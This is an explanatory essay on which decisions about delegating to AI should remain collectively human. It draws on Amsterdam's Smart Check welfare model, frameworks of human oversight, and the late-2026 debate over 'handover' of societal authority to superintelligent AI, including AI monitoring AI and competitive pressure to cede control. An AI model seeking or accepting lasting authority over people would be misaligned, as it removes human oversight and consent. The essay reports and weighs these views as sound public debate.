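# Which decisions about delegation to AI must stay collectively human, and why

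## Deciding to delegate and checking the results

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system work, or a decision, that a person or institution would otherwise handle. Benefits offices, hospitals and armies all do it to some extent. Much of the debate is about how often the system makes mistakes, whom they harm, and whether a human notices in time. But before any of those mistakes, someone decided to give AI that kind of work, or let it happen. Who should make that decision is a separate question from how well the system performs, as the case of a benefits office in Amsterdam shows.

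Anyone who applies for social assistance in Amsterdam first meets a caseworker, who looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, call the applicant in to city hall and sometimes visit unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over flagging applications for investigation. Data scientists trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and it calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier claims.

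People can ask three questions about such a system. Is it right about whether a particular application needs an investigator? Does it work well across thousands of applications and for every group of applicants? Should AI do this work at all?

*Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public entry on Smart Check, describes Amsterdam's procedure for checking individual results. One employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated, and a third, from another department, made the final decision. This is output oversight, in which humans check, correct or veto the individual results an AI system produces.

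The city also tested the system as a whole. An early version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team reweighted the training data, and the gap closed. But in a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. Accounts of the pilot's accuracy conflict. The Pulitzer Center article, whose reporters obtained several versions of the model and its data, reports that the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at picking the right ones. A project page on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to beat the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

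The question of whether AI should do the work at all came up long before the pilot. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, told the city to stop. Its members considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory. They thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the use of algorithms on citizens without democratic control. The developers responded to the first complaint by removing some of the variables. A better model would have done less to resolve the complaint about proportionality, and it would not have resolved the one about democratic control at all.

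The city went ahead, and its elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Council member Elisabeth IJmker saw that officials were informing the council, not asking it to vote. In November 2023 the alderman in charge ended the project because he could not rule out discrimination, and the following April the council agreed. Because the system failed, nobody had to say whether the city would have wanted a Smart Check that worked. IJmker thought the city's many protocols had hidden this kind of question, "where politics comes in, or ethics".

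When Amsterdam stopped the project, it went back to caseworkers whose flagging, by the city's own analysis, was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept. He pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision, though it hardly looked like one. He has a point, and it is a reason not to treat human work as a neutral default.

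The decision to delegate covers a whole class of tasks (here, flagging benefit applications), not a single case. It settles whether AI should do those tasks at all, with what aim and within what limits. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a working paper from the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna, makes the strong claim that this delegation matters more ethically than the flaws of the systems themselves. Engineers often use "delegation" more narrowly. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), delegating well means matching the system's capability and the amount of oversight to the task, which is sound advice for someone who already has the authority to hand the task over.

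### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation comes in degrees, and what separates them in practice is how much a person has to do to get a different result.

| Degree | What the AI does in a benefits office | What it takes for an official to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Gives the caseworker a score or a recommendation | Nothing extra: the caseworker decides anyway |
| Sets the default | Supplies an answer that holds unless the caseworker changes it | Overriding an answer already on the file |
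| Decides subject to a veto | Issues the decision, which an official may block | Noticing the case and stopping it in time |
| Decides alone | Issues the decision | No step in the process allows it; the applicant must appeal |

The official description of a system can mislead. According to the Algorithm Register, Smart Check "only advises", which was true of the final decision on a benefit. But the model also set the default for which applications got closer scrutiny. According to the same entry, applications it marked as worth investigating went to the enforcement department, while the rest stayed with ordinary income-support staff, who could still refer one onward if they saw a reason.

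Britain has a similar ambiguity. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most UK benefits, is testing a model that picks claims for review from Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. A month earlier, in a written answer to an MP, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department denied using AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, since a review of a claim's accuracy is not a fraud investigation and a person would decide on any penalty, but the model would still help to choose who is reviewed.

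Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, used a comparable scale to ask US crowdworkers how much AI involvement they would prefer in 100 tasks. The options were no AI, AI assisting a human, a human assisting AI, and full automation. No task had an average preference for full automation, and the most common answer was a human in the lead with AI helping. This is weak evidence about any particular task, because each got only about five answers per version of the survey and respondents agreed with one another very little. The survey is also seven years old, and trust in the machine was the factor most closely correlated with willingness to delegate, so better systems may well have changed the answers. The title's distinction between what AI can do and what people want it to do still applies, and the two have to be measured separately.

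Moving up the scale is itself a decision to delegate. Suppose that last year an application went to the investigators only if a caseworker agreed, and that this year it goes unless the caseworker objects. Even if the software is unchanged, officials have handed over something a person used to decide. They also now rely on people to overrule a machine, which people often fail to do. Amsterdam wrote work instructions to counter this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite having evidence against it. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI agents, requires every delegation to be explicit, to have an assigned level of autonomy and to be reversible, on the ground that organisations under pressure to produce "ratchet delegation upward".

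### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The most widely used vocabulary for human control blurs the line between checking results and deciding to delegate. *Human Agency and Oversight*, by Pratesi and Siebert, reproduces three definitions from the 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote while advising the European Commission. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene while engineers design the system, and monitors it once it runs. Only the third definition, a human in command, includes the choice not to use AI. This person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it.

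But the guidelines offer these as alternatives, so an organisation can appoint a reviewer in the loop, describe its system as under human oversight, and never consider whether AI should do the work. They also don't specify who should be "in command", so the head of Amsterdam's welfare department would qualify just as the city's elected council would. The EU's later AI Act makes output oversight a legal duty, because its human oversight requirement applies to systems in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises this as a requirement that high-risk systems allow human oversight during their operation.

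The 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 come closer to addressing the decision to delegate. The principle on human control reads "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and adds that the delegation must serve objectives humans have chosen. For *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about the principle. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, replied that "it's not clear what it would mean to violate that rule". People build AI systems and switch them on, so in some sense a person has delegated every decision such a system makes. Greene took the principle to mean that people do not mind machines making decisions as long as people have chosen which decisions machines make. For example, somebody has accepted that a walking robot, rather than the person controlling it, will choose where each foot lands.

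Greene's puzzle arises if "humans" means any human. Smart Check would then satisfy the principle, because city employees chose, designed and launched it. If the principle must specify who chooses, violations are easy to describe. An official might delegate something that only a council had the authority to delegate, or a system's role might grow without anyone choosing it.

He raised a second difficulty, which has become more pressing since. He asked how one can delegate anything to a machine that behaves flexibly without delegating everything. An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not kill anyone or spend all the firm's money on it, because both take that for granted. AI agents now get open-ended instructions like this, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes agents that can pass work on to a sub-agent or to an AI agent they have never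 dealt with. Whoever delegates then needs to think as carefully about the limits of the delegation as about the task.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Conn also interviewed, observed that people are too slow to step in in fields such as algorithmic trading. Where that is true, nobody can check each result before it takes effect, so people exercise most of their control when they decide to delegate, design the system and set its limits.

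### Deciding how decisions will be made

The general idea is older than the worry about AI. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998; published in *Ethics* in 1999) examines how people and institutions settle in advance how to handle a series of choices, so that they need not weigh each one on its merits. A legislature facing thousands of pollution cases can write a fixed rule, set a presumption that unusual facts may rebut, or hand the cases to an agency. Picking one of these strategies is a second-order decision. As a rough test, rational people pick the strategy that minimizes the combined burden of making the decisions and harm from errors. A rule takes a lot of thought beforehand and little afterwards, while delegation usually takes little advance thought about the substance but leaves the delegate plenty of work later.

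When the delegate is an AI system, the later work also takes little effort. Unless errors rise, the sum of effort and errors then favours delegating almost any repetitive task. This is a large part of AI's appeal to a benefits office, but Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit were clear that the sum leaves out other considerations, and these need close attention. Legislators may delegate because they lack information, but also because they cannot agree or want someone else to take the blame. Delegation can be an abdication of responsibility, and it can move a judgment from an elected body to one that voters cannot reach. Elected officials sometimes keep a decision for that reason, even when others know more. Administrative law has long dealt with this problem, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) reports that scholars now ask whether agencies that use AI can satisfy the law's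 limits on delegating power.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's account of control applies less well to AI. A delegator can demote the delegate to an adviser, overrule it, or end the delegation, and they suggest that knowing the delegation can be ended may be enough to keep a delegate from making mistakes. An agency that could lose its budget will respond to that threat. The threat has no effect on a scoring model like Smart Check, so the delegator must actually be able to end the delegation, which means keeping people who can still do the job.

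### Whose decision is a collective one?

Saying that such decisions should stay collectively human does not settle which group of people should make them. The obvious candidate is a legislature. In Statistics Netherlands' *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, an Amsterdam official said that the elected municipal council ultimately "must impose conditions on algorithms". A referendum would put the question to every voter. A citizens' panel asks a small group, often drawn by lot, to study the matter and then advise or decide. Amsterdam's Participation Council was similar, but its members represented particular interests and could only advise.

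A profession or a workforce can also act as the collective. Doctors, for example, settle among themselves what medical judgment requires. The Public Service Association, New Zealand's public-service union, warned in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that the country's benefits ministry had lost too many staff to monitor its growing use of automated decisions. The union has an interest in those jobs, but its members are also the people who would have to catch the errors. Courts tend to intervene later. South Africa introduced automated vetting for a relief grant in 2020, and the High Court afterwards found the system unconstitutional. The government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

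These bodies would not all give the same answer. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow human decision on a benefit claim and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients turned the AI down significantly more often than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses, and offering an appeal to a human official changed little. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a majority could approve a system in good faith while misjudging how much the people subject to it trust it.

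There are four competing views on who should decide. The first is that AI should do whatever the evidence shows it does better. The second is that humans must make some decisions, however well a machine would make them. The third is that a task should go to AI only if the public has approved it and can take the task back. The fourth is that the choice belongs to the people whose lives or work the delegation would change, such as patients, claimants, soldiers or staff.

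## The view that AI should do whatever it does better

Suppose a benefits agency makes a million decisions a year, one per applicant, and its staff get 10% of them, or 100,000, wrong. An AI system that got 6% wrong would make 60,000 errors, so each year the agency leaves the decisions to its staff, 40,000 more people get a wrong decision than need to. Some of them go without money the law entitles them to. This harm is as real as the harm from a faulty algorithm, but it is harder to see because the errors come from a process that was already in place.

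People who think AI should do whatever it does better start from numbers like these. They argue that refusing to delegate is a choice that harms people, and that whoever refuses owes those people a reason. The same goes for waiting. If the agency spends two years consulting the public before it switches, the delay leads to another 80,000 wrong decisions. A defender of this view may still think the consultation worthwhile, but has to count those decisions against it.

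The usual complaints about algorithms, that they are opaque and biased, also apply to people. A caseworker who flags an application may not know why it struck her as suspicious, and the reason she gives may not be the real one. Testers can run the same file through a model thousands of times with only the nationality changed, but they can't expect a fresh answer from a caseworker who has already seen the file. Smart Check was biased, but so were Amsterdam's caseworkers, and developers can at least try to correct a model by reweighting its training data, which isn't possible with people. Listing a model's flaws therefore settles little unless they are compared with the flaws of the people now doing the job.

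Proponents of this view favour the example of self-driving cars. According to Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, a report for the news outlet Axios, they reason that once statistics show autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. They apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters. When AI demonstrably does these things better than any person, they argue, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Driving suits their argument because nearly everyone agrees on what a good journey is, crashes are easy to count, and a person who insists on driving endangers other people too.

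### From single tasks to government

The same reasoning could apply beyond cars and benefit claims. One can think of the state as a service provider that pays pensions, settles disputes and inspects restaurants. If a firm may automate its services once a machine does them better, it is hard to see why a government may not. Planning and deciding at the top are also work that a machine might do better. Taken to its limit, the argument leads to handover, which means giving AI lasting authority over the direction of society, as opposed to particular tasks.

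The best-known defence of handover is *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to lump together. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects this. Handoverists want humans to keep putting their own interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. (An aligned AI reliably pursues the goals people meant it to have.) Alexander finds handoverism plausible. Like the argument about the benefits agency, it changes who does the work but keeps people as the beneficiaries.

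Alexander sketches five versions, including "President Claude" (Claude is the AI company Anthropic's model), "Parliament of Angels" and, the most extreme, "God". The writer and scientist Ruxandra Teslo thinks he favours "God". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the central passage of that version. If people built a godlike AI and established that it was fully aligned, Alexander would let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", simply by prompting it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

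A lot depends on Alexander's condition that the builders determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, which Teslo doubts anyone could ever do. An auditor can count the errors in a sample of the agency's million decisions, but there is no such sample of civilisations that gave up control. The condition also needs to specify who "our" refers to, since the engineers who test the system and the billions of people who would live under it may not be satisfied by the same evidence.

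It is uncertain how many people hold this view. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies does, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote, and the figure is an impression from conversations, not a survey. It also includes both people who welcome the idea and people who are resigned to it. One man who builds AI at a large company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exists, and he thought it better than everyone dying.

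That man was making a prediction. He did not argue that an AI would govern better than people do, so his remark does not support the view that it should govern. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, built a lecture at Harvard in October around this difference between predicting an outcome and favoring it. He described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reports his explanation that people share this view because they find it inevitable, not because they think it good. He said he despised the consensus. OpenAI's website published an adapted text, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on November 18, in which Ball notes that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

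Ball argued against inevitability by pointing to the labour market. If a believer in the silent consensus had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago, he said, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about pace, but it does less to show that people should stay in charge. Ball also weakened his case for keeping people in charge by conceding that many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors. Human primacy would then last only as long as humans performed well enough, which is close to what the handoverists already think.

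### The dispute of November 2026

On November 25 the argument became a public dispute between companies. Mills reported in Axios that a "common view inside Anthropic" was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and her detailed claim was narrower than the headline. Only some employees, she reported, had come to agree that people will end up giving superintelligent systems authority, that this can be safe, and that it is often the right thing to do. Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

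Other parts of her report rest on public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he told the *New York Times* that people will want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" once society has had time to adapt. That month he also told CBS that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might come to lead research, with humans taking their orders. But Mills also reports him as saying that people will often "want to stay in charge", even where a machine would decide better. That conflicts with the view that AI should do whatever it does better, because it means accepting worse results for the sake of something else.

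According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei answered the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to the old argument that an autocrat's efficiency does not justify taking away people's self-determination. Axios told Castro that it stood by the report.

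Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on automating particular tasks. He thinks giving AI more freedom is "clearly desirable in many cases" where it drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software from end to end, and that this will save many lives. But he would consider slowing or stopping some deployments, either to soften job losses or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI on its own.

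Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's own writing, and notes that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh lists one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, as expecting a "handoff", though that doesn't mean he wants one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches everything Amodei has said in public. He traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He also considers the first Axios report uncharitable, because people will of course give AI some decision-making power, as he was doing in his own coding session while he wrote.

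Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before. Mowshowitz reads the "top AI executives" in the Axios story as largely code for a message often put out by OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeat slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Outsiders cannot check what unnamed employees believe in private. It is more useful to ask whether Amodei's line holds up, which does not depend on his sincerity.

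The line works for the examples he gave. Designing a drug is a task, and a company that automates it governs nobody. Refusing a benefit claim is also a task that AI could complete, but it is an exercise of state power over a citizen. The same is true of auditing a taxpayer, rejecting a visa or setting bail. A government could keep its parliament and its elections, automate all these tasks, and end up with AI doing most of the governing that people encounter. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* includes a borderline example, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on the basis of human values. It is borderline because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments are for.

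So the distinction between governing and doing tasks identifies the clear cases but doesn't settle the ones in between, including Smart Check. His appeal to democratic processes is more useful there, because a legislature could say which of these tasks it regards as governing.

OpenAI gave its fullest reply on November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that keeping people in control is a reason both to go on building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to Castro. The OpenAI statement proposes two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes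 relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Altman and Brockman want the AI companies to agree on these limits among themselves, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

OpenAI's proposed limits on capability break, at least on paper, with the view that AI should do whatever it does better, because a cap means going without some things a more capable system would have done well. Downes, who writes about learning technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about the word "evolving", since a limit that rises whenever AI becomes more capable restrains nobody. Whether OpenAI's limits would restrain anyone depends on who may raise them and on what evidence, and an agreement among AI companies would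 leave those decisions to the companies.

### Better at what?

Comparing 10% with 6% assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as an error and how bad each error is. The agency can err by refusing benefits to someone who qualifies or by paying someone who does not. Suppose the million decisions break down like this.

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
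| AI system | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |

The AI system still has an error rate of 6% and makes 40,000 fewer mistakes than the staff, but it refuses twice as many people who qualify. Suppose one wrongful refusal does as much harm as *w* wrongful payments. The staff's errors then do 20,000*w* + 80,000 units of harm, and the system's do 40,000*w* + 20,000. The system does less harm only if *w* is below 3. Someone who thinks that leaving a family without food money is ten times worse than overpaying another family should keep the staff.

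Testing cannot reveal the right value of *w*, because it depends on a judgment about what the benefit is for, and people with different politics will disagree about that. A defender of the view can accept this and reply that humans should set *w* while AI does the rest. That is a good reply for the benefits agency, but it requires a human decision before anyone can compare how well humans and AI do the job. "Let AI do what it does better" therefore cannot settle every question about delegation.

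The 40,000 is also a net figure, so it doesn't show how many people would be worse off. If the system errs only where the staff would have erred too, nobody is. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, it corrects 94,000 of the 100,000 cases the staff got wrong, but gets wrong 54,000 of the 900,000 they got right. The net gain is still 40,000, but those 54,000 people are worse off. If they mostly belong to one group, that group has reason to object, even though there are fewer errors overall. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the total, but most people care about more than that, which is why Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias as well as accuracy.

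It can also be hard to measure whether AI does better. Smart Check was trained only on applications that someone had investigated. Nobody knew how many of the others caseworkers had wrongly let through, so the human error rate was partly a guess. The city also found that a system can behave differently in live use than in testing. To apply the view properly, an agency needs good figures for both the AI and its staff, covering the current population and the harms that matter, but often it will have only a figure for the AI based on last year's data and anecdotal evidence about the staff.

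These difficulties grow as the task gets closer to governing. A car journey has an agreed purpose, but much of politics is an argument about which purposes a country should have. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, goes further and denies that even a single person has one coherent will that an AI could work out and carry out. He argues that people and groups are coalitions of competing wills and that no arrangement lets all of them win, so a permanent peace "means permanent losers who are right to reject their own disempowerment".

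All governments have losers, but Zhou's argument rules out only those whose losers are permanent. A party that loses an election can win the next one, which is partly why it usually accepts defeat. Under Alexander's "God", there would be another election only if the AI chose to hold one.

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi raise a different objection. They argue that even AI with general human-level intelligence "does not hold out the promise of truly post-human bureaucracy". They also regard the idea of a coming superintelligence as a leftover from 1990s science fiction. That view looks weaker now, because by November Mills was reporting breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning that had convinced people in the industry that superintelligence was imminent. Their doubt about bureaucracy holds up better, because success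 in mathematics is poor evidence against it. A checker can tell whether a proof is right, but no such check can tell whether a city should spend its money on housing or on schools.

### Consent, and whether there is an alternative

Even an AI that governed well by every measure would face the objection that people had not consented to its rule. Zhou writes, "I do not consent," and Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

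A defender can answer that hardly anyone consented to the present arrangements either. Claimants don't choose their caseworkers, and people already live under experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Rost (2026) takes this comparison seriously in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in intelligence. He proposes six tests for an authority far more capable than the people under it, and first applies them to existing institutions that do not answer directly to a majority, a class that usually includes courts and central banks. The tests are legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether others can correct it), non-domination (whether it could interfere in people's lives at will), subsidiarity (whether it leaves decisions at the lowest level that can handle them) and institutional resilience.

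Good performance is not among the six, and it would not guarantee a pass on any of them. A central bank may set interest rates better than voters could, but voters also accept its authority because a legislature wrote its mandate, its governors have to explain themselves, and a later legislature can change the law. An AI could in principle work under the same terms, but people would then be delegating a task while keeping the power to take it back. The comparison with experts therefore supports a lot of delegation to AI, but very little surrender of that power.

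Mowshowitz agrees with opponents of handover that it is deeply unwanted and not a good solution. But he thinks every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. In his view, most AI companies know this, have no better plan, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that someone will think of something.

The instability comes from competition. Suppose one company keeps humans in charge of its decisions while a rival lets faster and cleverer AIs make them. If the AIs are better, the first company loses business until it copies the second. Armies and states face the same pressure. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", observing that organisations converge on giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes to escape this by using AI to monitor AI, so that aligned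 systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and people stay in control of both. Mowshowitz admires the proposal but thinks it is incomplete. It needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's evolving limits attempt something similar, so it matters whether Downes is right about them.

This is a strong criticism of the companies but a limited defence of handover, because it is an argument from necessity. It would hold even if AI governed somewhat worse than people do, so long as humans could not keep power. It also applies only once somebody has built superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right that human control cannot survive that step, then building superintelligence is itself the decision to hand over government, and any later vote comes too late. This makes it more important who decides whether to build it. Teslo reports, in a post Mowshowitz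 reproduces, that some of the people building it want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Competitors who would all like to slow down but cannot risk doing so alone have an ordinary coordination problem, which is the kind of problem governments exist partly to solve.

The argument that societies must delegate to AI or be conquered by those that do also doesn't apply to everyday delegation. Amsterdam could reject Smart Check and return to its caseworkers without risking conquest by a more automated city.

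## The view that some decisions must never be delegated

Suppose the benefits agency's AI system improved until it made fewer wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful payments than the staff. The value of *w* would no longer matter, and anyone who thinks AI should do whatever it does better would have little reason to keep the caseworkers. Some people would still object to an AI deciding who gets the money, or who goes to prison, because they think AI should never do certain kinds of task, however well it performs.

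Many objections to delegating decisions to AI are predictions that it will do the work badly, and they no longer apply once it does the work well. An argument for never delegating a type of decision has to hold even for an AI that reasons about values as well as people do. It also matters whether the argument rules out advice, because a ban on AI sentencing may change little if an AI can still recommend a sentence and a tired judge signs it.

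### Wisdom and respect

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the classic case for this view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw it as a first step towards automated therapy. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum found the question just as disturbing and thought it was obscene even to ask it.

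One of Weizenbaum's arguments is that nobody should yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, such as judging, because nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) read him as objecting that computers lack compassion and wisdom. That argument would fail if a computer became wise. Weizenbaum doubted that one could, because he thought people learn what matters to them by living a human life. But a system trained on what people have written about their lives might give wise answers without having lived one, and people can test whether it does.

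He also argued that respect, understanding and love are not technical problems, and that people should therefore keep some roles however capable computers become. Better reasoning by computers would not weaken this argument, but the argument applies to fewer tasks. Someone who confides in a therapist may want a person to understand her, and excellent replies from a machine would not give her that. An applicant at a benefits office may only want the right payment on time. Under either argument, a judge may consult a computer as long as she supplies the wisdom and respect herself.

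### Descriptions and evaluations

The philosopher Scott Robbins, in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), distinguishes descriptive machine outputs, such as "man" or "black bag", from evaluative ones. Some evaluative terms, like "bad", only pass judgment, while others, like "suspicious", also describe. He would restrict machines to descriptions. A camera system could report that someone is alone and loitering, but a human would have to decide whether that made the person suspicious.

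In *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins (2025) gives four reasons not to delegate evaluation to machines. Nobody can measure how effective an evaluating machine is. Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. They should not be in a position to change people's values. And people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which contemporary AI cannot provide.

*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) develops the points about measurement and considerations. If an algorithm flags a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it was right. No such test shows whether a hiring algorithm picked the best candidate, because even if the new employee does well, the firm may have turned away someone better. Hiring committees therefore argue about the criteria, such as how much weight to give publication and citation counts. Common software for explaining an AI's output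 estimates how much each input contributed. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to guess how the hiring committee reasoned, without speaking to it.

Part of this argument depends on what AI systems can do. They can now write out reasons for a recommendation and answer objections to them. Those may not be the reasons that produced the recommendation, but the same is true of a caseworker's reasons. If an AI could argue about hiring criteria as well as a committee member, the missing considerations would no longer distinguish the two. The measurement problem wouldn't distinguish them either, since nobody can verify that a human committee chose the best candidate.

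The point about moral agency would remain, though philosophers dispute how much it rules out. Formosa and Ryan, replying to an earlier paper by Robbins and Aimee van Wynsberghe, conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing machines with moral skills, provided people do it responsibly. Robbins's worry about values would remain too. If a system's labels settle what counts as suspicious, the police may adopt its standard without anyone debating it. A system with good judgment could have this effect more easily, because people would trust it more.

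Robbins's rule is unusually strict about advice. It counts "suspicious" as an evaluation whether or not an officer has to act on it. Smart Check, which "only advised", would break the rule because "worth investigating" is also an evaluation. But a system that reported an applicant's savings as above the legal limit would comply, even if the office's software then refused the application automatically. This is odd if the worry is about power over applicants. The rule is also hard to apply. "Loitering" sounds like a description, but it usually implies that the person has no good reason to be there. Developers can also turn an evaluation into a prediction, for instance by training a model to predict whether investigators will find an irregularity. People can check the prediction, and the value judgment moves into the choice of what to predict. Robbins could accept that if people make the choice,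 since he most wants them to control which facts justify an evaluation.

Sparrow et al. (2025) raise a different problem for advice in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that asserting something is an action, and that only a moral agent can give reasons or evaluate them. If so, a judge cannot take an AI's word that a defendant is dangerous as she might take a probation officer's. She could presumably still treat it as a reading from an instrument whose track record she knows. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, similarly argues that a judge needs a system that finds specific, documented cases, because she cannot base a ruling on an approximation of cases she has never seen.

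### Judges who could stand trial

Many defences of human judgment rest on the claim that people catch errors machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this defence to "wear thin as technology evolves" and look for one that won't. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be vulnerable to decisions of the same kind. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day face a jury herself, and knowing this should affect how she judges. That possibility also makes the verdict a form of self-rule, in which citizens judge one another. An AI judge could not find itself on trial, so they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

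Better reasoning does not affect this argument, because the argument is not about the quality of the verdict. Under this argument, AI may still give advice, as long as someone who could be in the defendant's place actually does the judging. A sympathetic review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend one another's work, adds that authoritarian legal systems are among the keenest on automatic judgments of guilt or "trustworthiness", since they place the authorities above the people they judge.

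In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One such end might be to stop judges from being harsh to people unlike themselves. If an AI judge had no class or friends to protect, it might not need that restraint, and role-reversibility could then be necessary only for human judges.

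In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. An AI could give lighter sentences in the cases where a merciful judge would. Whether that would be mercy depends on whether mercy has to come from someone who might have been in the defendant's position, though a defendant who gets the same shorter sentence either way may not care.

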